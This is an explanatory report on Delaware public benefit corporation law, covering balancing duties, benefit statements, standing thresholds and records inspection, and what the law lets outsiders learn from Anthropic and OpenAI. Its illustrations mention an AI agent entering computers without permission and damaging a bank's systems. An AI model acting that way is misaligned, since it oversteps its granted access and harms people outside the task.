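# Public benefit corporation status and outside access to AI developers' internal information

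## What a public benefit corporation is and what outsiders want to know

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose founding document names a public benefit that its directors must weigh alongside profit for its owners. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, are both PBCs under Delaware law. Each has a great deal of unpublished information about its AI systems, including how they behaved in safety tests, what has gone wrong with them, and why the board agreed to release one. Whether a PBC's legal duty to consider the public also gives the public a right to see such information depends on corporate law.

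### Corporations, boards and Delaware

A corporation is a legal person distinct from the people who own and run it. It can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Its owners, called stockholders, hold its shares. To create a corporation, the founders file a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with a state government. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets anyone do this, wherever they live, and the charter needs little more than a name, an address in the state, the number and classes of shares, and a purpose. Most companies can simply state that their purpose is to engage in any lawful activity, but a PBC has to be more specific.

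Stockholders of a large company elect a board of directors to manage it. The board hires the chief executive and makes or oversees the major decisions. Because directors manage other people's property, they owe fiduciary duties, which are duties to act for someone else's good and not their own. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes two of them. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to put their personal interests ahead of the company's, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Directors owe both to the corporation and its stockholders. Courts enforce these duties subject to the business judgment rule, under which they will not second-guess a decision that a board free of conflicts made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. Anthropic, in explaining its own governance, says that the rights to elect, remove and sue directors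 "belong exclusively to the stockholders."

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state that chartered a company governs disputes among its stockholders, directors and officers, whichever court hears them. New York's highest court applied the doctrine in 2025 in *Ezrasons, Inc. v. Rudd*. A New York company that owned shares in Barclays, the British bank, had sued dozens of the bank's current and former directors and officers on the bank's behalf. English law allows only shareholders on the company's official register to bring such a suit, and the plaintiff was not on it. The court upheld the dismissal, although New York's own rule would have let the plaintiff sue. One reason Judge Cannataro gave for the court was that a company could face conflicting demands if its management had to satisfy several states' rules at once.

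So founders choose their corporate law when they choose where to file, and for large American companies the choice is usually Delaware. More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 have their legal home there, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*, which credits a flexible statute, a specialist business court with a deep body of past decisions, experienced local lawyers and a fast filing office. (The Division is hardly neutral. Taxes and fees on business entities brought the state about $2 billion in fiscal 2025.)

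The internal affairs doctrine puts the chartering state in sole charge of relations among a company's insiders, while territorial law governs the company's relations with everyone else. Buccola (2018), in *Opportunism and Internal Affairs*, finds this division puzzling. Anthropic, for example, is a Delaware corporation with its main address in San Francisco. Delaware law governs a stockholder's claim that the directors failed in their duties, but a user injured in San Francisco by the company's product would ordinarily look to California law. Public benefit status is part of corporate law, so it falls under the rules for insiders. An outsider who wants information therefore starts at a disadvantage, whatever benefit the charter names.

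### What makes a company a PBC

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines a PBC as a "for-profit corporation," and ordinary corporation law applies to it except where the subchapter adds to or differs from that law. The main addition is a duty to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The charter must name at least one such benefit, which can be artistic, religious, medical, scientific, technological or almost anything else that does some good to someone other than the stockholders in their capacity as stockholders.

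Anthropic's stated public benefit is broad even by that standard. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the federal securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes the benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's "long-term benefit." The wording has changed once. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 charter referred to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity," and that every later version up to 2024 referred to the long-term benefit instead. Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained the charters from the State of Delaware and put copies in a shared online folder, where Willison read them. Outsiders can therefore get the charter with some effort, but it contains only one sentence about the public benefit.

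The PBC form widens the range of things directors may consider. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above what Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that, according to Gadinis, the directors would have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public square. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the public square as well. The contrast may be less sharp than it appears here, because how tightly the law binds ordinary directors to stockholders' profit is disputed (Anthropic calls it "the subject of a rich debate" and declines to enter it). PBC status would have affected what Twitter's directors could consider, but it would not by itself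 have let anyone outside the boardroom see more of their deliberation.

### Nonprofits, California charities and B Corps

The name leads people to mistake PBCs for charities. A nonprofit has no stockholders to pay its surplus to, and it must spend its money on its stated purpose. It also answers to public authorities in ways that a PBC does not. Willison had been tracing OpenAI's mission statement through the public filings that nonprofits make each year to the IRS, the federal tax agency, and someone asked him for the Anthropic equivalent. PBCs don't make such filings, so he turned to Anthropic's charters instead.

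The confusion is worse in California, where "public benefit corporation" means a charity. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* explains that a California nonprofit public benefit corporation may not distribute profits to anyone and that its assets belong irrevocably to charitable purposes. Its founders can dissolve it but cannot take the assets back. Most of these corporations must register with and report to the state attorney general, who oversees them. The guide treats for-profit benefit corporations separately, as companies accountable to their shareholders. California's own for-profit version must post a yearly benefit report on its website or supply it on request. Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a Californian who sees "PBC" after either company's name could reasonably but wrongly expect the attorney general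 to supervise it as a charity.

The expectation is half right for OpenAI, which includes both a nonprofit and a PBC. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board of the for-profit PBC, OpenAI Group. Charity law applies to the Foundation because it is a nonprofit, and would still apply if OpenAI Group were an ordinary corporation. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so it shows more clearly what the PBC form does alone.

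Certified B Corporation, or B Corp, is a private certification, separate from the legal status. B Lab, a nonprofit founded in 2006, grants it to companies that meet its standards. B Lab's *Benefit Corporation vs. B Corp* (2023) described an assessment of social and environmental performance with a pass mark of 80 points, a public profile of the results, and recertification every three years. The legal status requires no such assessment. A company obtains it by including the required language in its charter, and reports on its own performance. The two overlap because B Lab requires certified companies to make a legal commitment to people other than stockholders, which a corporation usually does by becoming a benefit corporation. B Lab also promoted the model law on which many states based their benefit corporation statutes. It notes that Delaware's statute requires less transparency than the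 model, under which companies report to the public every year.

### Which AI developers are PBCs

Delaware created PBCs in 2013, according to *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025). Anthropic's charter named a public benefit as early as 2021. OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory, added a for-profit arm, and announced in May 2025 that this arm, then a limited liability company, would become a PBC still controlled by the nonprofit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that raising money might be easier for a "fully normal company" but that OpenAI did not want to be one. O'Brien and Beaty also list Musk's AI company, xAI, as a PBC, which it was for a time.

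Alphabet, the parent of Google and Google DeepMind, is an ordinary corporation. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share offering, but ABC News points out that the motto had no legal force. A PBC's stated benefit has some legal force because it is in the charter and the directors must weigh it.

There is little experience with PBCs as large as the two AI developers. Those with publicly traded shares have been much smaller companies, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software firm Veeva Systems. Anthropic has now joined them, pricing its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, with trading on the Nasdaq due to start the next day (Anthropic, 2026). When the sale closed on 20 November, the company put the total at 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026).

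### What outsiders want, and four kinds of access

Internal information here means what a developer knows about its systems and its own decisions but does not disclose. It includes test results, such as how much help a new model gave when testers asked it before release how to make a pathogen. It also includes incident records, such as the log of an AI agent that entered computers it had no permission to use. Training methods, such as which behavior the developer rewarded in a model, are internal information that a rival would pay well for. Board papers also count, such as the minutes of a meeting at which directors considered a worrying test result a week before a competitor's launch.

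Investors want information about anything that affects the value of their shares, which for an AI company includes the chance of a disaster. Securities filings give them some of this, but the company writes those filings itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) read the registration statement closely and concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety. An investor could hardly tell whether he is right without seeing how the board had decided when safety was expensive. Regulators have more use for test results and incident records, and need them early enough to act. Researchers want methods and raw results so that they can check what the company has published. A person whom an AI system has harmed wants to know what the company knew beforehand, since a lawsuit may depend on it.

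"Access" can mean four things in these arguments. The most limited is receiving a report that the company writes, deciding what to include within whatever rules apply. A PBC's periodic statement to its stockholders about its public benefit is an example.

Inspecting records goes further, because it gives access to documents the company made for its own use. Stockholders of Delaware corporations have a limited right to inspect records. The Delaware Division of Corporations says the state's recent changes to the rules were meant to reduce the burden on companies that receive inspection demands while keeping core documents available to stockholders.

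Compelling documents means demanding them with the force of law. An attorney general may do so by subpoena during an investigation, and a party to a lawsuit may do so once the case has progressed far enough. The company can contest how much it must hand over, but it cannot simply refuse.

The last kind of access is working inside the company, where an outside evaluator can examine systems and question staff while the work is going on. By Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, Anthropic will accept such embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The four kinds of access have no simple ranking. An embedded evaluator may learn more in a week than a subpoena produces in a year, but works there under an agreement with the company. The company cannot cancel a subpoena, though a subpoena produces only what a lawyer thought to ask for.

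Which of the four does PBC status itself give, and to whom? Anthropic writes that the form lets directors balance public interests against stockholder value but "does not make the directors of the corporation directly accountable to other stakeholders." That leaves the stockholders, and since November 2026 anyone who can afford a share of Anthropic can be one. Delaware law counts such a person as an insider. In practice, the new stockholder knows no more about the company's models than someone who owns no stock, and has one vote per share against a founders' entity with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The first things to establish are what the statute gives that small stockholder and whether any of it extends to people who own no stock.

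## What the Delaware statute requires

Delaware's law on PBCs consists of eight short sections, 361 to 368, of the state's general corporation statute. They give every stockholder a periodic report and larger stockholders a limited right to sue, but people who own no stock get neither. Anthropic's stock market listing has greatly changed who counts as a larger stockholder.

The most recent amendments that the Delaware Code lists for these sections date from 2020. The legislature amended the corporation law again in 2026, but Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions changes only to §§ 242, 275 and 312. Section 242 governs charter amendments, including those that turn a company into a PBC or back again, but the new wording concerns votes on matters such as how many shares a company may issue. The state constitution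 requires the approval of two-thirds of the members of each house for any further change, as the Delaware General Assembly (2026) notes in its synopsis of the bill.

### Forming a PBC and telling investors about it

Under § 361, ordinary corporation law applies to PBCs except where the other seven sections set a different rule. A PBC's stockholders therefore have the same right as any other stockholders to ask for company records under § 220. None of those seven sections adds to that right.

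Section 362 requires the charter to state in its heading that the company is a PBC and to name a specific public benefit. How specific the benefit must be is an open question. In *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, a practice note for lawyers, Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020) advise companies to choose something narrower than the general good but broad enough to still apply if the company changes its methods. In their example, the charter of a company that gets nutritious meals to school children should mention the meals but not how the company currently provides them. They also think the named benefit does more for accountability than the vaguer interests of society at large, because it is easier to tell whether directors are attending to it.

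Anthropic's named benefit does poorly by that test, because it is hard to think of any year's results that would prove a company had failed to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A benefit such as providing school meals is easier to check, because a stockholder can count the meals.

Several rules ensure that investors know a company is a public benefit corporation. If its name doesn't include "public benefit corporation" or "PBC", the company must tell people who buy new stock from it that it is one, unless the sale or the company is covered by federal securities registration. Section 364 requires a note on stock certificates, and § 366(a) requires one in every notice of a stockholders' meeting. The company owes these notices to its investors, and the notices disclose only its legal form.

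Section 363 once set the votes required to adopt or drop PBC status. Its remaining provision forbids a nonprofit corporation without stock to merge with a PBC, which prevents a charity from using a merger to move its assets into a company that can pay dividends. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit of that kind, so it could not merge with OpenAI Group.

### The balancing requirement and its limits

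Under the balancing requirement in section 365(a), the board "shall manage or direct" the company in a way that balances the interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the named public benefit. The section assigns no weights. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo point out that the named benefit has no priority over the other interests, and that the duty applies even when the board is selling the company, where directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek the best price. They give employees, creditors, customers and suppliers as examples of people materially affected. For an AI developer, the group could also include people who have never used its products, such as the owner of a computer that one of its agents broke into.

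Under section 365(b), neither the charter's public benefit provisions nor the definition of a PBC gives directors a duty to people who stand to gain from the public benefit or whom the company's conduct affects. Directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and part of what they owe the stockholders is to consider everybody else. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo explain that the drafters took care that balancing would not create new types of interests. Anthropic's charter shows why they might have worried. Its beneficiary is humanity, so if directors owed a duty to every beneficiary, anyone alive could sue them for releasing a model, and perhaps for holding one back.

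The exclusion covers only duties that would come from PBC status. A person injured by a company's product can still sue under any law that would apply to an ordinary corporation.

The rest of § 365(b) protects directors against their stockholders. A balancing decision satisfies a director's fiduciary duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." The last condition is met if at least one sensible person could have approved the decision. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo describe the provision as a business judgment rule written into the statute. They see two ways for a stockholder to attack a decision by unconflicted directors. The stockholder could allege that the directors abandoned one of the three interests, or pursued it so feebly that they were consciously disregarding it. The stockholder could also allege that the directors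 pursued all three but made a trade-off that no rational person would make.

Suppose testers find that a new model gives real help with making a pathogen, and that better safeguards would take three months. A rival is about to launch. The directors read the test report, question the staff, argue about the danger and the revenue, and vote to release the model at once. A stockholder who sues must show that no sensible person could have voted that way. That would be hard if the model already had some safeguards and the directors had heard a respectable argument that these were enough.

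The stockholder has a better case if the managers left the test result out of the board papers. The danger to the public is the same, but the directors decided without a fact they needed. They still have a defense, because Delaware generally lets directors rely in good faith on what a company's officers tell them.

The protection for informed decisions thus gives directors a reason to ask for internal information, but no reason to share it. The statute also does not require them to record how they balanced the required interests. Cooley GO, a law firm's website for startups, still advises boards to state in the record of a major decision that they balanced those interests, in order to minimize liability. A reader could not tell from that statement alone whether the board had debated the decision seriously or copied the wording from a template.

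Under § 365(c), a director's ownership of company stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest, unless it would also do so in an ordinary corporation. Most people would see a conflict when a director owns a great deal of stock, because that director gains personally whenever the board prefers profit to the public benefit. The rule matters at Anthropic, where the chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on the board and is one of seven cofounders. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, expected the share sale to make all seven of them billionaires. Directors with that much company stock can still be legally disinterested when they weigh revenue against safety.

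The same subsection limits directors' personal liability. Any Delaware corporation may include a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Whether a company may reimburse a director's legal costs and losses also depends on good faith. Under Section 365(c), a failure to balance by a director with no conflict of interest counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith for these purposes, unless the charter says otherwise. The usual charter clause therefore covers it. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo conclude that a stockholder who cannot show a conflict would have to seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, instead of damages. Such a suit is less attractive to bring because stockholders' lawyers usually take their fees from the money they recover.

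### The benefit statement

Section 366(b) is the only rule in the subchapter that makes a PBC produce information about its conduct. At least once every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the named public benefit and the interests of the people it materially affects. The statement must include:

1. the objectives that the board has set for promoting them;
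2. the standards that the board has adopted to measure progress;
3. objective factual information, based on those standards, about the company's success in meeting the objectives;
4. an assessment of that success.

The "objective factual information" that § 366 requires has to match only the standards that the board itself chose. A board that measures responsible development by the number of safety papers its staff publish can comply by counting papers. Section 366 would require it to report on serious incidents only if it had chosen to measure them, and few boards would choose to. The experts whom the Associated Press consulted about Anthropic made a similar point about its governance as a whole, saying that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Section 366 does not require an auditor, a filing with the state or the disclosure of any particular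 test result.

The statement goes to stockholders. Section 366(c) allows, but does not require, a company's charter or bylaws to call for more frequent statements, publication, or the use of an outside standard or certification. Cooley GO notes that many companies post the statement on their websites anyway and use it to "tout" their good works.

A private company's stockholders are mostly founders, employees and professional investors, who may have signed confidentiality agreements. Once the company is listed, anyone can become a stockholder by buying a share, and § 366 does not require stockholders to keep the benefit statement confidential. Anthropic's next statement should therefore reach the public in practice, whether or not its charter requires publication.

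The subchapter sets no penalty for a late or missing statement. The ownership threshold in § 367 covers suits to enforce the balancing requirement and does not mention § 366. On that wording, the owner of a single share could ask a court to order the company to provide an overdue statement. The order would have limited value because the company writes the statement about itself.

### Who can sue, and how much stock it takes

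Under § 367, only stockholders may enforce the balancing requirement, and they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less.

For a private company of Anthropic's size, 2% is out of almost everyone's reach. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). At that valuation:

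2% × $965 billion = $19.3 billion.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, in what BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) described as a strong debut. The offering price had valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so a 2% stake had grown to somewhat less than $30 billion. (It was less because the $1.5 trillion is a fully diluted valuation, which includes shares that the company may issue later, while § 367 counts only outstanding shares.) But once the shares were listed, a stockholder no longer needed 2%, because $2 million worth of shares was enough. That was 24,097 shares at the offering price of $83. On the morning of 4 December, 17,477 shares would have been enough, because the price was $114.44, according to *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻.

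The listing thus cut the stock a plaintiff needs from $19.3 billion to $2 million. Pension funds and mutual funds often hold far more than $2 million of stock in a company this large, and many of Anthropic's employees surely do too. A hundred people with $20,000 of stock each could also qualify by suing together.

Section 367 leaves in place the usual conditions for a derivative suit. Under § 327, the plaintiff must generally have owned stock at the time of the disputed decision. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 could not bring a derivative suit over a model the company released that spring. The plaintiff must also first ask the board to act, or explain why asking would be futile.

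The threshold seems to prevent the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that Anthropic set up to help keep its directors to their mission, from suing on its own to enforce the balancing requirement. The Trust's power comes from a single share, which has no economic rights and which, according to the Associated Press, the trustees cannot sell. One share is far less than 2% of the total, and a share that nobody can buy has no obvious market value. The Trust would have to use its votes to elect and remove directors, or find other stockholders willing to go to court.

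OpenAI Group was still unlisted in November 2026, so the 2% test still applies to it. Microsoft easily meets that test. Fortune reported that Microsoft held about 27%, worth around $135 billion, when OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. At that price, a 2% stake was worth about $10 billion. OpenAI put the Foundation's stake at about 26% at the time, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank reported holding about 11% at the end of that year. Later share sales may have diluted these stakes but are very unlikely to have reduced any of them to 2%.

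None of the three is much like a member of the public. The Foundation already appoints the board and has little reason to sue it. Microsoft is a business partner with a better route to internal information than any in the PBC statute. In its 2025 agreement, it negotiated rights, lasting until 2030 at the latest, to what Fortune quotes as the "confidential methods used in the development of models and systems."

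Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo raise a possible way around the threshold. When one corporation owns or controls another, a stockholder of the parent can sometimes sue on the subsidiary's behalf in a double derivative suit. A small stockholder of an ordinary parent company might therefore be able to enforce the balancing requirement at a PBC the parent owns. They suspect, however, that Delaware's existing case law makes this largely impracticable. Such a suit would not help at Anthropic or OpenAI, because Anthropic has no parent and the OpenAI Foundation, as a nonprofit, has no stockholders.

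Stockholders can also use § 367 to argue for more profit, since their own financial interests are among those the directors must balance. In their letter in Anthropic's prospectus, the founders write that the company held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors" (quoted in Gadinis 2026). An investor with $2 million of stock might think that decision too generous to the public. Section 365(b) protects the directors' decision to hold the model back just as it would have protected a decision to release it.

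The last section, § 368, leaves the law for other corporations unchanged. Alphabet's stockholders, for instance, gain no new claim from it.

### What changed in 2020

The 2020 amendments made the PBC form easier to adopt and easier to leave. The original 2013 statute required the approval of 90% of the stock for a company to become a PBC, which the legislature lowered to two-thirds in 2015. Leaving the form also took a two-thirds vote. Stockholders who objected to a conversion could often demand appraisal, in which a court sets the fair value of their shares and they receive that amount in cash. The 2020 amendments removed these special rules, so a company can now adopt or drop PBC status through an ordinary charter amendment approved by the board and a majority of the voting power. Veeva Systems, a listed company since 2013, converted in 2021.

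The lower voting threshold matters more for giving up PBC status than for adopting it. Under the statute's default rule, the board and the founders' entity, which holds 50.1% of the vote, could end Anthropic's PBC status without any other stockholder's support. Under the two-thirds rule, they would have needed other stockholders' votes. A charter can set a higher threshold than the statute, so Anthropic's may provide more protection.

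The numbers in Section 367's ownership threshold have not changed, but the threshold now applies to more types of suit. The section used to cover only derivative suits, as its old heading in Alexander (2016), in *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook*, shows. A small stockholder could therefore try to frame the claim as a direct suit, one over the stockholder's own injury. The present text bars "any individual, derivative or any other type of action" below the threshold.

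Since 2020, the statute has also protected directors against findings of bad faith unless the company's charter removes that protection. Previously, a company had to write the protection into its charter. The legislature has not changed § 366, which covers the benefit statement, since it passed the original statute in 2013.

### The model law in other states

Alexander, who chaired the bar committee that recommends changes to Delaware's corporation law, recalls that its members were "far from positive" when B Lab first approached them with its model law. They thought ordinary regulation was a better way to protect society and the environment. They also feared that wider duties would give boards too much discretion, which managers could abuse when fighting off a takeover. The governor and the secretary of state encouraged the committee to study the matter anyway. Alexander later helped draft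 the statute and then went to work for B Lab.

The model law is more demanding than Delaware's version, especially on reporting. It requires a yearly public report, which the company must post on its website, if it has one, and send to the state. The report must assess the company's overall social and environmental performance against a standard developed by an independent organization. In Delaware, the board can write its own standard and share the results only with stockholders.

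The model law also creates a lawsuit, called a benefit enforcement proceeding, for claims that a company has failed to pursue its public benefit or meet its reporting duties. Holders of 2% of the shares can bring one, as can any director, even one who owns no stock, an owner of 5% of a parent company, or anyone else the charter names. As in Delaware, the people who are supposed to benefit have no right to sue. The model law also rules out money damages for failing to create the benefit.

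The model law would have guaranteed outsiders a yearly document, but it might not have revealed much more about an AI developer. A company may leave proprietary information out of the version it posts, and developers would presumably treat training methods and many test results as proprietary. General standards such as B Lab's also mostly cover matters like workers, communities and the environment, so a company could do very well on all of these without disclosing what its models did in testing.

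A few states let an official act when a public benefit corporation stops filing reports. Minnesota's secretary of state revokes the status of a corporation that fails to file its annual report, and New Jersey may treat the status as forfeited after two years without one. The penalty is odd because taking away the company's label also frees its directors from a duty. Delaware's subchapter doesn't give any official even that power, and it doesn't mention the attorney general, whose authority over OpenAI came from charity law.

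### A duty or a permission?

Lawyers can read § 365(a) as requiring directors to balance interests or as little more than permitting them to consider the public. The wording favors a requirement. Under § 365(a) the board "shall" manage the company in a balanced way, whereas under § 366(c) a charter "may" require publication, so the drafters evidently distinguished between requiring and permitting. They could also have followed the constituency statutes of many other states, which usually allow directors to consider employees, communities and others without requiring it, but Alexander records that Delaware had rejected that approach. Anthropic tells investors that it is "required to balance" the three interests, and Gadinis quotes a July 2026 decision in which Delaware's Court of Chancery held that PBC directors "must" do so.

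The statute says directors "shall" balance competing interests, but the rest of it supports reading that duty as permissive. It assigns the interests no weights, so almost any trade-off can pass for a balance. A decision stands if one sensible person could approve it, directors without conflicts of interest are unlikely to pay damages, and the people with the most at stake cannot sue. A director might reasonably conclude that the board can give the public benefit as much or as little weight as it wants.

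The two readings lead to different results only when a board never discusses the public benefit. That board has done nothing wrong if the statute merely permits directors to consider the public, but it has broken the law if the statute requires a balance. The mandatory reading is much better on this point, because directors cannot have balanced an interest they never thought about. If a board discusses the benefit at length and then chooses the revenue, its decision will nearly always stand under either reading. Directors therefore have a duty to consider the public but almost no duty to do much for it.

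Both boards could send stockholders the same benefit statement, with the same objectives and favorable assessment, so stockholders would have to see the minutes to know which board had broken the law.

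## What courts have decided and what lawsuits reveal

Delaware created the PBC in 2013, but its courts did not rule on what directors must do under the balancing requirement until 29 July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that there had been no direct case law on PBCs before this decision. The plaintiffs were investors who thought the directors of a student lender had given up control of the company too cheaply.

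### The one decision on balancing

MPower Financing is a PBC that lends to international students so they can study in the United States. By early 2025 it was short of money, and its existing loans required it to have at least $17 million in cash on 31 January. *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (Glover and Korn, 2026) reports that two funds offered $20 million in new financing the day before the deadline. The funds already held about $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5% of its common stock. They wanted the option to convert that debt into shares at $2.04 each, and the price rose to $2.25 in the final terms. The price in MPower's 2021 financing round had been $15.50. If the funds converted everything, they would own about 85% of the company.

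The board left the decision to a committee of three directors who had no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and financial adviser and looked for other investors. In mid-March, holders of more than half the stock objected and demanded a vote. MPower's chief executive and the company's lawyers also recommended a vote, but the committee approved the deal on 28 March without one. Holders of roughly 30% of the stock then sued the committee members for breach of fiduciary duty and the funds for aiding and abetting the breach.

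Under the 1986 *Revlon* case, directors of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price in a sale of control, and judges examine more closely than usual whether they acted reasonably. Cook held that PBC directors have no duty to put price first, because § 365(a) requires them to balance it against two other interests. He left open whether judges should still review PBC directors' decisions more closely in such sales, perhaps by asking whether the balance they struck fell outside a reasonable range. He did not need to decide that question because § 365(b) already protected the committee.

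The plaintiffs conceded that the committee members were independent. The decision also had to be one that some sensible person could approve. Cook read this requirement as the old test for corporate waste, which a plaintiff meets only if the company got nothing for what it gave. MPower had received money it badly needed. To argue that the committee was uninformed, the complaint attacked only its search for other investors, and the plaintiffs conceded that they could not allege gross negligence. In a later brief, they argued that the committee had done no balancing, but Cook rejected this as too late and unsupported and dismissed the case without a trial.

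Cook treated balancing as a duty, but his reasoning could make that duty hard to enforce. He suggested that because PBC directors must inform themselves about all three interests, a plaintiff under the closer form of review would have to allege an unreasonable failure on all three. Taken literally, that would protect a board that had studied the price carefully but never asked about the public. The result did not depend on this suggestion, and a later judge may read it more narrowly. The plaintiffs had no reason to press the point because they wanted a better deal for stockholders, and their complaint did not address what the committee knew about the students.

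The protection also helps a company's business partners. Directors who meet the conditions of § 365(b) have satisfied their duties, so Cook found no breach that the funds could have aided. An investor that pressed an AI company's board to release a model early would have the same defense if the directors were informed and had no conflict. The investor would still be liable for its own wrongdoing.

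Cook contrasted public benefit corporations with ordinary ones by drawing on the Delaware Court of Chancery's *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, argued that directors owe duties to stockholders as investors in many companies. The law firm Morris James (2024) explains that this theory would require directors to do what was best for the whole economy, even at their own firm's expense. The court dismissed the suit and, according to Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta*, found that directors have no duty to protect their stockholders' investments in other companies. Greco and Guarnera (2026) report in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that Cook quoted *McRitchie* for the rule that ordinary directors must maximize the corporation's long-term value for its stockholders, and an older case for the rule that they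 may consider other people only as a means to that end.

PBC status therefore somewhat changes what directors must consider. Suppose a developer's AI agent damages a bank's computers, and an index fund owns shares in both companies. If the developer were an ordinary corporation, its directors could disregard the bank's loss unless it was likely to hurt the developer too. Directors of a PBC would have to weigh the loss because the bank is materially affected. The fund would still need a way to find out whether they had weighed it.

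Several things keep cases like *Drakes Landing* rare. MPower's investors easily met the ownership threshold in § 367, but small stockholders usually cannot. Most PBCs are private, and their large investors can often protect themselves by contract or take a board seat instead of suing. Section 365(b) makes a plaintiff likely to lose, and § 365(c) makes damages unlikely even for one who wins. Section 365(c) may offer directors less protection than it appears to, because it applies only "absent" a conflict of interest, and Cook observed in a footnote that it does not specify whose conflict counts. If one director's conflict could remove the whole board's protection, large stockholders on AI companies' boards would matter more than they seem to now.

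Court decisions are a poor guide to how PBC boards behave when nobody sues. They show what judges will enforce, and in this case only what a judge would do with a complaint that conceded a great deal. No Delaware court has ruled against a board for neglecting its public benefit, but that would be true whether every board took the benefit seriously or many ignored it and no stockholder could tell.

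### How a stockholder inspects records

Cook remarked twice that the plaintiffs could have inspected MPower's records before suing and had chosen not to. Section 220 gives stockholders of every Delaware corporation this inspection right, though the legislature narrowed it in March 2025.

Any stockholder, even one with a single share, can use § 220. The stockholder must send the company a written demand under oath, with proof of ownership if a broker holds the shares. The demand must describe "with reasonable particularity" which records the stockholder wants and why. If the company refuses, or does not reply within five business days, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order an inspection. Judges take these formalities seriously. McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements* describes three demands by stockholders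 of FloSports, who alleged that the company had stopped holding stockholders' meetings and sharing financial information. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they had not followed the procedure.

The stockholder must also have a proper purpose, which § 220 defines as one "reasonably related to a stockholder's interest as a stockholder." Valuing the shares and investigating possible wrongdoing by directors both qualify. Wanting to inform the public probably would not qualify by itself. To investigate wrongdoing, a stockholder needs a "credible basis," meaning some evidence from which a judge could infer that wrongdoing may have occurred. Delaware judges describe this as the lowest burden of proof in the state's law.

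In March 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court decided what evidence stockholders can use to meet the credible-basis test under § 220. The justices voted 3–2 to let judges consider, in exceptional circumstances, evidence that emerged after the demand (Rosenello and Brown, *Hindsight Is 20/20*, 2026). They also accepted hearsay if it is reliable enough (A&O Shearman, *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules*, 2026). A careful news report that quotes unnamed employees might therefore be sufficient, which would help stockholders of AI companies because leaks are often their only sign of trouble. The case, against the media company Paramount Global, arose under the old version of § 220, but the credible-basis test has survived the amendments.

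The main change in 2025 was to what a successful stockholder receives. Judges could previously order a company to produce emails if its formal records were inadequate, although Morris James (2026) notes that such informal materials were already "the exception and not the rule." The current text, which the legal website Counsel Stack reproduces, limits "books and records" to nine kinds of document:

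- the charter;
- the bylaws;
- minutes of stockholders' meetings from the past three years;
- communications to stockholders generally from the past three years;
- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of their actions;
- materials that the board or a committee received "in connection with actions taken";
- annual financial statements for the past three years;
- agreements that give particular stockholders certain control rights;
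- questionnaires about directors' and officers' independence.

The Delaware Code allows two exceptions. First, if the company has no minutes or annual financial statements, or if it is listed and has no independence questionnaires, a judge can order it to produce the "functional equivalent" of the missing records. Second, a stockholder can seek any other specific record, but must show a compelling need for it and have clear and convincing evidence that it is "necessary and essential" to the purpose.

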